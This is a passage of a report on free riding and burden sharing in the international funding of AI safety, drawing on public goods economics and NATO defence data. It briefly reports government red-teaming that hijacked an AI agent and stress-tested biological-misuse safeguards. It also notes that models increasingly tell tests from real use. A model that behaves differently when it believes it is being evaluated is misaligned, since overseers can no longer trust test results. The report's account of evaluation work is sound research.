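# Free riding and burden sharing in the international funding of AI safety

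## What AI safety public goods are and who is asked to pay for them

AI safety is the work of finding and reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems could do through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Governments, companies and universities all do some of this work, and much of what they produce also helps people who paid nothing towards it, many of them in other countries. How states divide the cost of something that benefits them all is an old question in economics and international politics, usually called burden sharing. A state's burden is what it spends on the shared good, which analysts usually express as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) so that they can compare small and large countries.

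### The basic terms

Ten farms share a flood plain. Each metre added to the river bank costs £10,000 and saves every farm £2,000 in flood damage. A metre is worth building because it saves £20,000 in total, but no farm will build it alone, since it would spend £10,000 to save £2,000.

The bank is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. It protects a farm that gave nothing, and protecting that farm does not reduce the protection of its neighbours. The benefit a farm gets from its neighbours' spending is a spillover. If the farms act separately and build the bank lower than would be best for all ten, the result is underprovision. Free riding means, more narrowly, paying less for a shared good because others are paying for it. A farmer who would have piled up some earth, but stops because a neighbour has started, is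 free riding. A farmer who pays little because of poverty, or because the farm is on a hill and never floods, is not. The accounts would not show the difference, because they record only how much each farmer paid.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples of global public goods. Ocean fish do not qualify, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. Satellite networks do not qualify either, because their operators can shut out anyone who does not pay.

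In AI, a repaired software flaw is a public good like the flood bank. In July 2025 a team from the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, for security flaws. The team found two weaknesses and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

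Suppose the product had users in fifty countries. One government paid the testers, and the citizens of all fifty became safer, so the other forty-nine governments received a spillover. But showing that any of them was free riding would require evidence that it would have tested the product itself had the Americans not done so. A company's account of a successful collaboration cannot provide that evidence.

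### Institutes, evaluations and compute governance

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions, which were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and share information with policymakers, companies and other countries. It is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and has no say over when companies release models. Britain's body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The American name follows a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.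 "AI safety institute" is still the most convenient term for all of these bodies, though their purposes differ. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, lists voluntary testing agreements with companies and also the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

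A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are standard sets of questions that yield a score. In others, testers try to break a model's safeguards with the developer's consent. From May 2025 the British institute attacked the safeguards that OpenAI had built against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and it strengthened its defences between rounds of testing. The institute's team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that results from before a model's release often fail to predict its behaviour in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

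Compute governance means controlling, tracking or verifying the chips and data centres that train and run advanced AI. Chips appeal to governments because they are physical, so a state can detect them, count them and deny them to others much more easily than it can training data or a model's abilities (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handful of firms control the design of the chips, their fabrication and the critical equipment for making them. Tracking chips could also help verify an international agreement. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are doing something harmless, a secret and dangerous project would lack the chips it needs.

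### The goods in question

Evaluation methods are the easiest AI safety public good to share across borders. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). An international network of ten institutes, including those of the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed joint guidance in 2026 on choosing tests and keeping results comparable. Evaluation findings are shared less freely. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal to be as open as possible about methods while withholding biological, chemical and cyber test material and techniques for breaking safeguards, which could help an attacker.

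Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, resembles basic science in that any developer can try a method once it is published.

Shared scientific assessments are public in that anyone may download them. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Far fewer countries and organisations run it. Britain commissioned the series, and its institute staffs the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Singapore similarly convened the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with contributors from 13 countries.

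The same document calls for shared reporting of serious incidents, so that countries are warned of failures or attacks elsewhere. It also calls for hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing their secrets. Such proof is part of the wider task of verifying chip controls, which would give each party to an agreement some assurance that the others are complying.

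Producing these public goods takes computing power, money and specialist staff, which, as Blomquist and colleagues note, are scarce and can be withheld by their owners. An engineer who is testing one model cannot test another at the same time. Developers can also withhold access to their models, and Britain's institute has no legal power to demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. A state may therefore be willing to pay for a public good but unable to produce it.

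Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Better tools for seeing how a model reaches its answers can help both supervisors and competitors, and Blomquist and colleagues expect states to hoard such advances. The Singapore Consensus is more hopeful, comparing much safety work to the accident information that Boeing and Airbus share without either losing much competitive advantage. The disagreement is partly about how much safety work also advances capability. Testing protocols and incident procedures are fairly easy to separate from capability, but alignment methods often are not, so a state's willingness to share probably depends on the type of safety work.

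### Why firms underinvest, and why states then face the same problem

A company that makes its model safer bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit, because many of the harms fall on outsiders. Those harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that does not.

A model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows one route to the shortfall. A single provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and both sides can buy data for safety training. Firm *i* ends up with an effective amount of

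$$k_i + (n+1)^{\rho}$$

where $k_i$ is the data the firm buys for itself, $n$ is the data the provider buys, and $\rho$ marks the provider's data down for being less suited to the firm's own tasks. The firm's data help only that firm, while $n$ appears in every firm's sum and so acts as a small public good inside the industry. The provider earns its money from access fees that it bargains over with each customer. It therefore captures only part of what its safety work is worth, and it may do too little. The customers, competing with one another, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so underinvestment is not a universal law even in this model. Tsoy also confines the analysis to everyday errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and sets catastrophic risks aside.

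*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers that firms undersupply exploratory research because it needs money up front and its results leak to rivals. The standard remedy is a public grant. Governments can also set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model this raises investment, though a strict minimum lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

Those remedies work inside one country because a government can tax and compel. No authority can do either to all states, and the benefits cross borders regardless of who pays. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that every state is affected by AI development in other states, so national regulation may fail to protect a country even at home. A finance ministry that considers paying for an evaluation team is therefore in roughly the same position as the single farm.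 It would bear the full cost while much of the benefit went abroad, and if another country paid instead, it might get most of the protection for free.

States may also spend little on safety for fear of falling behind a rival that spends the money on capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes such races from free riding. Low spending alone is consistent with both, but the two can differ in how a state responds to others' spending. A free rider cuts its safety spending when others raise theirs, while a state holding back out of fear might spend more once it sees its rival do so.

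If everybody benefits from AI safety, everybody might be asked to contribute in proportion to income, and measuring each country's burden as a share of GDP suits that view. But only a few states are home to the companies building the most advanced systems, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good may dilute the responsibility of those companies and states. Poorer countries also worry that safety requirements will slow their development. The UN climate convention responded to a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Economic theory can predict who will pay, but it does not settle which of these views about who should pay is right.

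### Why the evidence comes from military alliances and foreign aid

The direct record for AI is short because the first institute, Britain's, is only three years old. Even if all ten members of the network had published a budget for each of those years, an economist would have about thirty numbers, and the real maximum is lower because several members started later. There is also no agreed way to separate safety spending from spending that makes models better.

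Far more data exist on defence and aid spending than on AI safety funding. NATO, the military alliance founded in 1949, has published its members' defence spending for decades, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected figures on foreign aid since the 1960s. Defence and aid resemble AI safety in at least one way, because one country's spending can benefit others. An army that deters an attack on the alliance protects allies who spent little on it, and a donor who pays to contain an epidemic abroad spares other donors the expense. With long runs of data on many countries, economists can test whether one member spends less when the others spend more. Their findings on defence and aid are based on measured spending, but applying them to AI safety is an inference, which is weaker wherever AI safety differs from deterrence or aid in who benefits and in what a contributor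 gets for itself.

This report is about which states are likely to pay too little for AI safety, and whether free riding would be the reason. The answer depends first on how separate contributions combine, since some goods need everyone's effort and others only one good attempt. The report then explains why, in theory, states acting alone provide too little, and why they still pay something. It then covers the evidence from NATO, studies of whether countries nearer a threat pay more, and aid donors' experience with money that they pool or earmark for their own purposes. The budgets of AI safety institutes and the costs of policing chips come after this evidence, because the sums alone cannot show why a state paid them.

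## Which kinds of public good AI safety contains

A state that leaves safety work to others risks that they will keep the results to themselves or produce too little without its help. These risks vary from one good to another because some benefits are easier to withhold, and some goods need effort from every state while others need it from only one.

### Withholding the benefit

Economists call a good excludable if someone can stop others from benefiting from it. The tools of AI safety are often excludable, but the safety they produce is not. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the core good, safe and controllable AI systems, from the means of achieving it, such as testing frameworks and emergency response systems. If a government prevents an AI-assisted pandemic, countries that did nothing to help also benefit. But it can classify the test that revealed the danger and choose which allies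 may see it.

Most of the tools stop being excludable once they are published. A developer can patent an alignment method or keep it secret, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such advances to reach the rest of the field eventually, because AI safety researchers usually post their papers and code openly. By contrast, the country where an accident happens may be the only one that knows about it, and it can keep the warning from everyone else until the news gets out.

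### Adding up, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount provided equals the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person forges one link. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

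Suppose state A supplies 9 units of safety effort, B supplies 8 and C supplies 2.

| Rule | Total | Whose extra unit raises the total | Effort that adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 + 8 + 2 = 19 | Anyone's | None |
| Weakest link | Lowest = 2 | C's only | 13 units (7 of A's, 6 of B's) |
| Best shot | Highest = 9 | A's only | 10 units (all of B's and C's) |

Under summation, free riding is gradual. If A goes from 9 units to 12 and B responds by dropping from 8 to 5, the total is still 19 and B has saved three units. Under best shot, B and C can stop altogether without losing anything, as long as A continues. Under the weakest-link rule, C gains nothing from the others' extra effort, and cutting its own from 2 to 1 would halve what it receives. A and B may well cut back to 2 because C is doing so little, which is the reverse of free riding. When a weakest-link good is in short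 supply, the more likely explanation is that someone cannot pay or does not much care about the good.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, puts this into a short model, written with teams of programmers in mind. Each participant $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$ to maximise

$$v_i P(X) - c_i x_i$$

where $X$ is the total under whichever rule applies, $P(X)$ is the probability of success, $v_i$ is what success is worth to the participant and $c_i$ is the cost of a unit of effort. Under summation a participant wants the total to rise until $v_i P'(X) = c_i$, when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. The participant with the highest ratio of value to cost, $v_i/c_i$, wants the largest total. Once that participant has supplied it, nobody else has a reason to add anything, so one pays for everything and the rest free ride. Best shot gives the same result. It is this extreme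 because the model ignores how income affects spending. Under the weakest-link rule the participant with the *lowest* ratio sets the limit.

The participant that cares most about a public good may not be the one that can provide it most cheaply, so a participant with higher costs may end up doing the work. For example, a state with no leading AI developer might care most about an evaluation that a developer's home government could carry out for less.

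Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where participants chose in sequence. Choosing in sequence probably helped the weakest-link groups. In Varian's model, participants who choose simultaneously can get stuck at any equal level of effort, even zero, because nobody gains by exceeding the others. If they choose in turn, the first knows that the second will match a reasonable level of effort, so they reach the highest of those levels. Governments that set their budgets without knowing what others will do may not do as well.

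The economist Scott Barrett is more hopeful about goods that need only one supplier. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he considers a good that either exists or does not, such as a new vaccine. Let $C$ be its cost and $B_1$ its value to the state that values it most. If $B_1 > C$, that state will probably pay for it, alone if necessary. If $B_1 < C$ but all the states together value the good at more than $C$, they have to organise a joint effort, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. Suppose an alignment breakthrough is worth 12 to one state, 6 to a second and 2 to a third. At a cost of 10, the first state would fund it. At a cost of 15, no state would fund it alone, although it is worth 20 to the three together.

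Barrett's view is compatible with Hirshleifer's because they measure success differently. Barrett asks whether the good is provided at all, and Hirshleifer asks how far its quantity falls short of what would be best for the group. For example, A may pay for a first version of a safety method and then stop improving it, because further work would mostly benefit B and C.

### Where the AI goods belong

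*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016), an early attempt by the research project AI Impacts to sort the AI goods, uses five categories from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. Besides the three rules above, they include mutual restraint, where countries refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they all do the same thing, such as following one standard for oil tankers. In Barrett's scheme, neither of these needs cost sharing. Some AI safety goods may likewise require agreement or enforcement but hardly any money.

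Grace imagined governments leading the development of superintelligence. Grace classed the technical problem of controlling it as a single best effort good, like defence against asteroids, and expected some government to make a substantial attempt unless a race prevented it. Not seizing the benefits for one country was classed as mutual restraint. But private companies lead the field, and they capture only part of the benefit of safety work, so the comparison with asteroids is weaker.

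Blomquist and colleagues (2025) treat shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, like the phasing out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They classify basic safety capability and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI as weakest link. They classify fundamental advances as best shot, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. The standards fit less well than the other two examples. The work of writing a standard adds up, but once the standard exists, countries gain by using the same one, so it is closer to Barrett's coordination goods.

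Sorted by the same two questions, the goods from the previous section look like this.

| Good | Can its producer withhold it? | How contributions combine |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Until publication | Best shot, with later additions by users |
| Evaluation findings | Yes | Roughly by adding up |
| Alignment methods | Until others publish or copy them | Best shot |
| Scientific assessments | Not once published | Best shot, since one good report serves everyone |
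| Incident reports | Yes | By adding up, with a gap wherever a country hides a failure |
| Checks on chip controls | The data, yes; the resulting stability, no | Weakest link |
| Safe development everywhere | No | Close to weakest link |

Contributions to evaluation add up because there are many models and each could be dangerous in many ways. One institute can test whether models help with fraud while another tests cyber attacks, and the world learns from both. Several small budgets may still achieve less than one large budget of the same total. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually has to limit how much computing power an AI agent may use during a test, and it found that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. Ten institutes that each stop a test early could all underestimate a model that one well-funded institute would have measured correctly. In that case, a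 small state's money would achieve more if it helped fund someone else's large test.

The argument for treating alignment as a best-shot good is that every developer can use a published method, and nobody needs the second-best one. Barrett's example of the polio vaccines is a parallel. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research to benefit Americans, and the whole world now uses the results. Best-shot provision can fail when no rich country has enough to gain, which Barrett gives as the reason companies developed few vaccines for diseases that afflict only poor countries. Safeguard failures that occur mainly in languages few wealthy customers speak could be neglected for a similar reason.

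Progress in alignment may, however, come from many partial improvements rather than one breakthrough. In that case it is closer to summation, and a state that funds a modest project still contributes. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds 60 projects, makes sense on either view, since the projects could be many small steps or many attempts at one breakthrough. A breakthrough also helps only where developers adopt it. Polio is similar, since discovering the vaccine was a best shot, but eradicating the disease requires every country to eliminate it.

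Preventing unsafe development nearly follows the weakest-link rule because, as Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus, failures and misuse in one place can cause harm anywhere. The rule does not hold exactly, since extra care by the safer developers still lowers the total risk. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a tenth has a 50% chance, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.99^9 \times 0.5$, or about 54%. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would reduce it only to 50%, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would reduce it to about 10%.

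Good intentions do not remove the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone takes a harmful step by mistake rises with the number of people who can each take it on their own judgement. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous release safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%, and with twenty developers it is 64%.

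The number of links in the chain depends on who can obtain a powerful model. Few companies can train the most advanced ones, and controls on chips are partly meant to keep it that way. But some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. For cyber attacks, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two recent open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. A lapse by one developer can therefore give users in almost every country access to a dangerous model.

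When the weakest link is poor, richer states can pay to strengthen it. The campaign against smallpox cost about $100 million in international assistance and, by an estimate Barrett cites, saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, he describes the voluntary contributions, which made up about two-thirds of the assistance, as miserly. Compulsory payments covered the rest. Eradication depended on the weakest link, but one donor's money could replace another's, so each donor could leave the bill to the others.

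Countries that could not afford smallpox vaccination welcomed help, but a careless AI developer may be a rich company in a rich state that has decided to move fast. Paying such a company would probably achieve little, and the problem would then be restraint and enforcement. Contributions to AI safety may therefore matter most where outside money has the least influence.

### Who should act, and who can afford to

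The Oxford report by Blomquist and colleagues names three difficulties in calling AI safety a global public good: diluted responsibility, development equity, and the entanglement of safety work with capabilities.

If everyone treats safety as a summation good, in which a unit of effort counts equally whether it comes from Kenya or the United States, responsibility is diluted. This assumption is reasonable for testing, but much less so for preventing a reckless release, where the developer and its home government can do far more than anyone else. Companies already lose some of the value of their research to rivals, and would have even less reason to invest if governments expected them to share their safety advances.

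Fairness to poorer countries is a particular problem for weakest-link goods. Monitoring AI wherever people develop or deploy it means monitoring in nearly every country, including those with the fewest engineers and the least money. Blomquist and colleagues want any global arrangement to include training and technical help for such countries. Without that help, requiring the same minimum from every country would cost the poorest the largest share of their income, for protection against systems that other countries built.

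### Secret findings and free tools

Some goods, such as warnings of disease outbreaks, are public only if their producer chooses to share them. When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world, with no country able to keep it out. The International Health Regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Barrett uses the case to show how weak a voluntary system is.

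Keeping an evaluation finding secret could do similar damage if a government learned that a widely used model was dangerous and protected only its own networks. But others can still benefit from a secret finding. When American testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, they needed to tell only OpenAI, whose repair protected users everywhere. Publishing the details first would have helped attackers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information. Secrecy therefore does less harm when someone who can fix the problem is told about it. With open-weight models, there may be nobody who can, since copies are already in circulation, so the case for warning other governments is stronger.

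Inspect, the free evaluation software that AISI released in 2024, raises the opposite issue. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to it. AISI reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. This is technically free riding, as Apollo spends less on a framework because the British government pays for one. It is also a good outcome, because a second framework would have added little and Apollo now builds its new tests on the shared one. For a best-shot good, free riding saves money that the group would otherwise waste, and does harm only if everyone waits for someone else to begin.

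Free software does not remove the shortage of staff, computing power and access to models, and a state also needs secure places to run untrusted code. AISI published a guide to this supporting work in June 2026 because every team that attempted serious evaluation had been inventing it from scratch. Published tests also become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers introduce new benchmarks and developers improve on them, game them and finally reach the top score. A method for writing tests remains useful however many people use it, but a particular set of questions may not, which gives institutes a reason to publish their software and keep some of the questions private.

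### Safety research that also improves capabilities

The overlap between safety and capabilities runs both ways, since some safety work needs powerful systems to function at all. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that also adds capability. This training method rewards a model for answers people prefer, which makes it both better behaved and better at its tasks. A state that shares such a method with a rival may reduce the danger from the rival's systems while helping it catch up.

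Some safety work can be shared without revealing sensitive capabilities. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think that verification methods and shared protocols are the AI work most suitable for rivals to do together. Blomquist and colleagues also count shutdown mechanisms, testing frameworks and tools that detect harmful content as separable from capabilities, but not evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning. Which evaluations are separable may therefore change as AI systems do more of the testing.

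Alignment can also increase danger without making a model more capable, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), whether a particular method raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question, and alignment papers should include a short assessment of that risk.

A funder could try to set a limit on how much capability its grants produce. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund whose research partly leaks into capabilities. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose a share $\rho$ of each pound advances capabilities and the rest advances safety. A pound spent purely on safety produces $a$ units of protection, and a pound that goes into capabilities creates a need for $k$ further units. The grant helps only if

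$$(1-\rho)a > \rho k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho < \frac{a}{a+k}$$

If $a$ and $k$ are equal, the funder can tolerate leakage of up to a half. If capabilities create three times as much need as safety work satisfies, the limit is a quarter. In the full model, the fund pays only for projects whose measured leakage is below a threshold set safely under the limit.

The proposal's weak point is how it measures leakage. It relies on how closely a project's results track general capability, which is easier to check for a finished benchmark than for research that has not begun. Applicants would also have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work, a practice known as safetywashing. The same practice could distort national accounts of safety spending, because a government that counts capability research as safety would appear to carry a larger burden than it does. The error would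 be greatest in the countries with the largest AI industries.

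## Why states acting separately provide too little: the Olson–Zeckhauser model

Even honest accounts of safety spending would show only what each state paid. To explain the amounts, economists usually start from a theory that Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser developed for NATO in the 1960s, when many Americans were complaining that their country paid too much of the alliance's costs. The smaller European members spent a lower share of their income on defence, although they were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that the same pattern would appear if every government pursued only its own national interest, whereas some observers had attributed it to American moral superiority.

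### The premises

In the model, allies want one public good, the deterrence of a common enemy. Total deterrence is the sum of their contributions, and a unit costs every ally the same. An ally's forces give it no benefit beyond the protection all the allies share. Each government chooses its own spending without bargaining, taking the others' spending as given.

Spending by allies works like extra income. A government that would have bought 15 units of defence alone, and whose allies supply 10, can buy 5, be just as safe, and keep the money it would have spent on the other 10. It will normally spend a little of that money on more defence and the rest on other things, so its own contribution falls as its allies' contributions rise. In equilibrium, each government's spending is its best response to what the others spend.

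### A worked example

Suppose a state's welfare is

$$x^{0.9} \cdot Q^{0.1}$$

where $x$ is what the state consumes itself and $Q$ is the total amount of the public good. A unit of either costs 1. A state with this formula that is alone in the world spends a tenth of its wealth $w$ on the good. If other states give $S$, it behaves as though it had $w + S$ to spend and wants a total of a tenth of that. Its own contribution is therefore

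$$g = 0.1(w + S) - S = 0.1w - 0.9S$$

If the result is negative, the state gives nothing, because it cannot sell back protection that it would rather not have.

A large state with wealth of 100 would give 10 if it were the only funder, and a small state with wealth of 20 would give 2. When each benefits from the other's giving, the large state still gives 10. The small state's formula comes to 2 − 9 = −7, so it gives nothing, and the total is 10.

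That total is too low. A state values one more unit of the good at $x/(9Q)$. For the large state this is 90/90 = 1, which is what the unit costs, so it stops there. The small state values the same unit at 20/90, or about 0.22. The unit is worth 1.22 to the two states together and costs 1, yet neither buys it. The best total is 12, where the two valuations add up to 1. Olson and Zeckhauser found that this result holds whenever the members would still like more of the good, because each member stops when the next unit is worth its cost to that member alone.

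The cost also falls unevenly. The large state pays 10% of its wealth and the small one pays nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser explained why with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. If each gave the same share of its income, another unit of defence would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, because it would protect twice as many people. A unit costs them both the same, so Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, and Big Atlantis will end up giving a larger share. This is the exploitation hypothesis, that large members carry a disproportionate share of the cost while small ones free ride. Olson regretted the moral overtones of "exploitation", since both countries are only following their interests. A "large" member is one that places a high absolute value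 on the good. This is usually because its national income is high, but a country that feared the enemy more than an equally rich ally did would also pay more than its share.

With the numbers above, a state with wealth below 90 gives nothing when the other state has 100. A state with 95 would give 2.6 and the larger one 7.6, leaving both with 92.4 to consume. A review of the theory, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), proves that contributors with the same preferences always end up with the same private consumption in the model, whatever wealth they started with. Real contributors of different sizes do not, so the pure model overstates how much a smaller state will cut back.

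The exploitation result, unlike underprovision, has an exception. A government in extreme danger may put all of any gain into defence, and then help from allies does not reduce its own effort. Olson and Zeckhauser point to Britain, which maintained or perhaps increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised.

### Privileged groups

The shortfall depends heavily on how wealth is divided. If five equal states share the same 120 units of wealth, each has 24. Each then gives $g = 2.4 - 0.9 \times 4g$, or about 0.52, and the total falls to 2.6.

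| Division of 120 units of wealth | What each state gives | Total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 100, one with 20 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Two states with 60 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12 |
| Five states with 24 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Ten states with 12 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 12 |

The unequal pair does best because one member gets most of the benefit and acts almost as if it were the only beneficiary. In a group of equal states, each gets a small fraction of the benefit from what it pays for and can rely on several others to contribute. But if the large state in the unequal pair lost interest, the small one would give 2 and the total would drop from 10 to 2.

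Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to pay for it alone. In the earlier example, the state that would spend 10 on an alignment breakthrough worth 12 to it makes its group privileged. If the breakthrough cost 15, no state would buy it alone, and the group would be "intermediate". Its members are few enough to notice whether each is helping, so they may or may not reach an agreement. In a very large, or "latent", group, nobody notices one member's contribution, and the group gets nothing unless it can punish those who do not pay or reward those who do. This is why states levy taxes instead of asking for donations. There are fewer than 200 states, and only a handful matter for most AI safety goods, so they form a privileged or intermediate group. Being privileged guarantees only that the group gets some of the good. Each of the ten equal states in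 the table would buy some if it were alone, but together they provide only about a ninth of the best total.

An agreement could raise the total to 12, for example by having every state pay a tenth of its wealth. Five equal states would all gain, since each would pay 2.4 instead of 0.52 and get 12 units instead of 2.6. The small state in the unequal pair would lose, because it would pay 2 to raise the total from 10 to 12, an increase worth only about 0.4 to it. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) show more generally that when countries pay in line with how much they value the good, all of them gain if their incomes are not too unequal or if there are many of them. Agreement is therefore easiest to reach where states acting separately provide the least, and a small state that already benefits from a rich one's spending has the least reason to sign.

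### Neutrality and crowding out

If equal states provide so little, it might help to move money towards the states keenest on the good. In many cases this would change nothing. In the example, every state that pays anything ends up consuming $9Q$, because that is the point at which another unit is worth what it costs. If $n$ states pay and their joint wealth is $W$, then

$$W = 9nQ + Q, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{W}{9n+1}$$

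Total funding depends on the contributing states' combined wealth and their number, but not on how that wealth is divided among them. If one of the five equal states gives 0.3 to another, the giver cuts its contribution by 0.3, the receiver raises its own by 0.3, and the total stays at 2.6.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this neutrality holds even when contributors have different tastes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result in 1986. Neutrality holds only for transfers among contributors, and only if no contributor loses more than it was giving.

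Compulsory payments have the same problem. If the five states each had to pay 0.3 into a common fund, each would cut its voluntary gift by 0.3. Economists call this crowding out. Crowding out is slightly less than complete when the money comes from a state that was giving nothing. If the small state in the unequal pair has to pay 1, the large state reduces its gift from 10 to 9.1, and the total rises only to 10.1. Nine-tenths of the small state's payment has in effect gone to the large state, whose consumption rises from 90 to 90.9. An international body that made small members pay could therefore share the cost more evenly but raise little extra money.

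Non-payers can sometimes gain by giving money to the payer, as Faias and colleagues explain. If sixty small states with wealth of 20 each handed 1 to the large state, it would have 160 and give 16 instead of 10. Each small state would end up slightly better off. But each would do better still if it kept its 1 while the other fifty-nine paid, so the scheme needs its own agreement.

Laboratory experiments only partly support neutrality. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem and found that moving income between group members did not change the total they gave, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni found that taxes only partly crowded out voluntary gifts, and concluded that people get some private benefit from giving. Both experiments studied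 individuals, so they are weak evidence about finance ministries, which may adjust more carefully or hardly at all.

### Sharing the cost of each unit

Olson and Zeckhauser thought American appeals to fairness would mostly cause resentment, because the small allies' contributions already matched their interests. They recommended changing how much each ally paid per unit. If the large state in the example pays five-sixths of every unit and the small state pays one-sixth, both want a total of 12. Each state's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit, so neither stops contributing too early. The small state is still worse off than when it paid nothing, which makes it hard to get its agreement.

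Their other remedy was a union of several small allies. A union of the five equal states would want 12 units, the best total, because it would count the benefit to all its members.

### The NATO and United Nations data

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the exploitation hypothesis on 1964 figures for the 14 NATO members other than Iceland. They measured income by gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP.

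| Country | GNP, billions of dollars | Defence budget, % of GNP | Rank by defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 12 |
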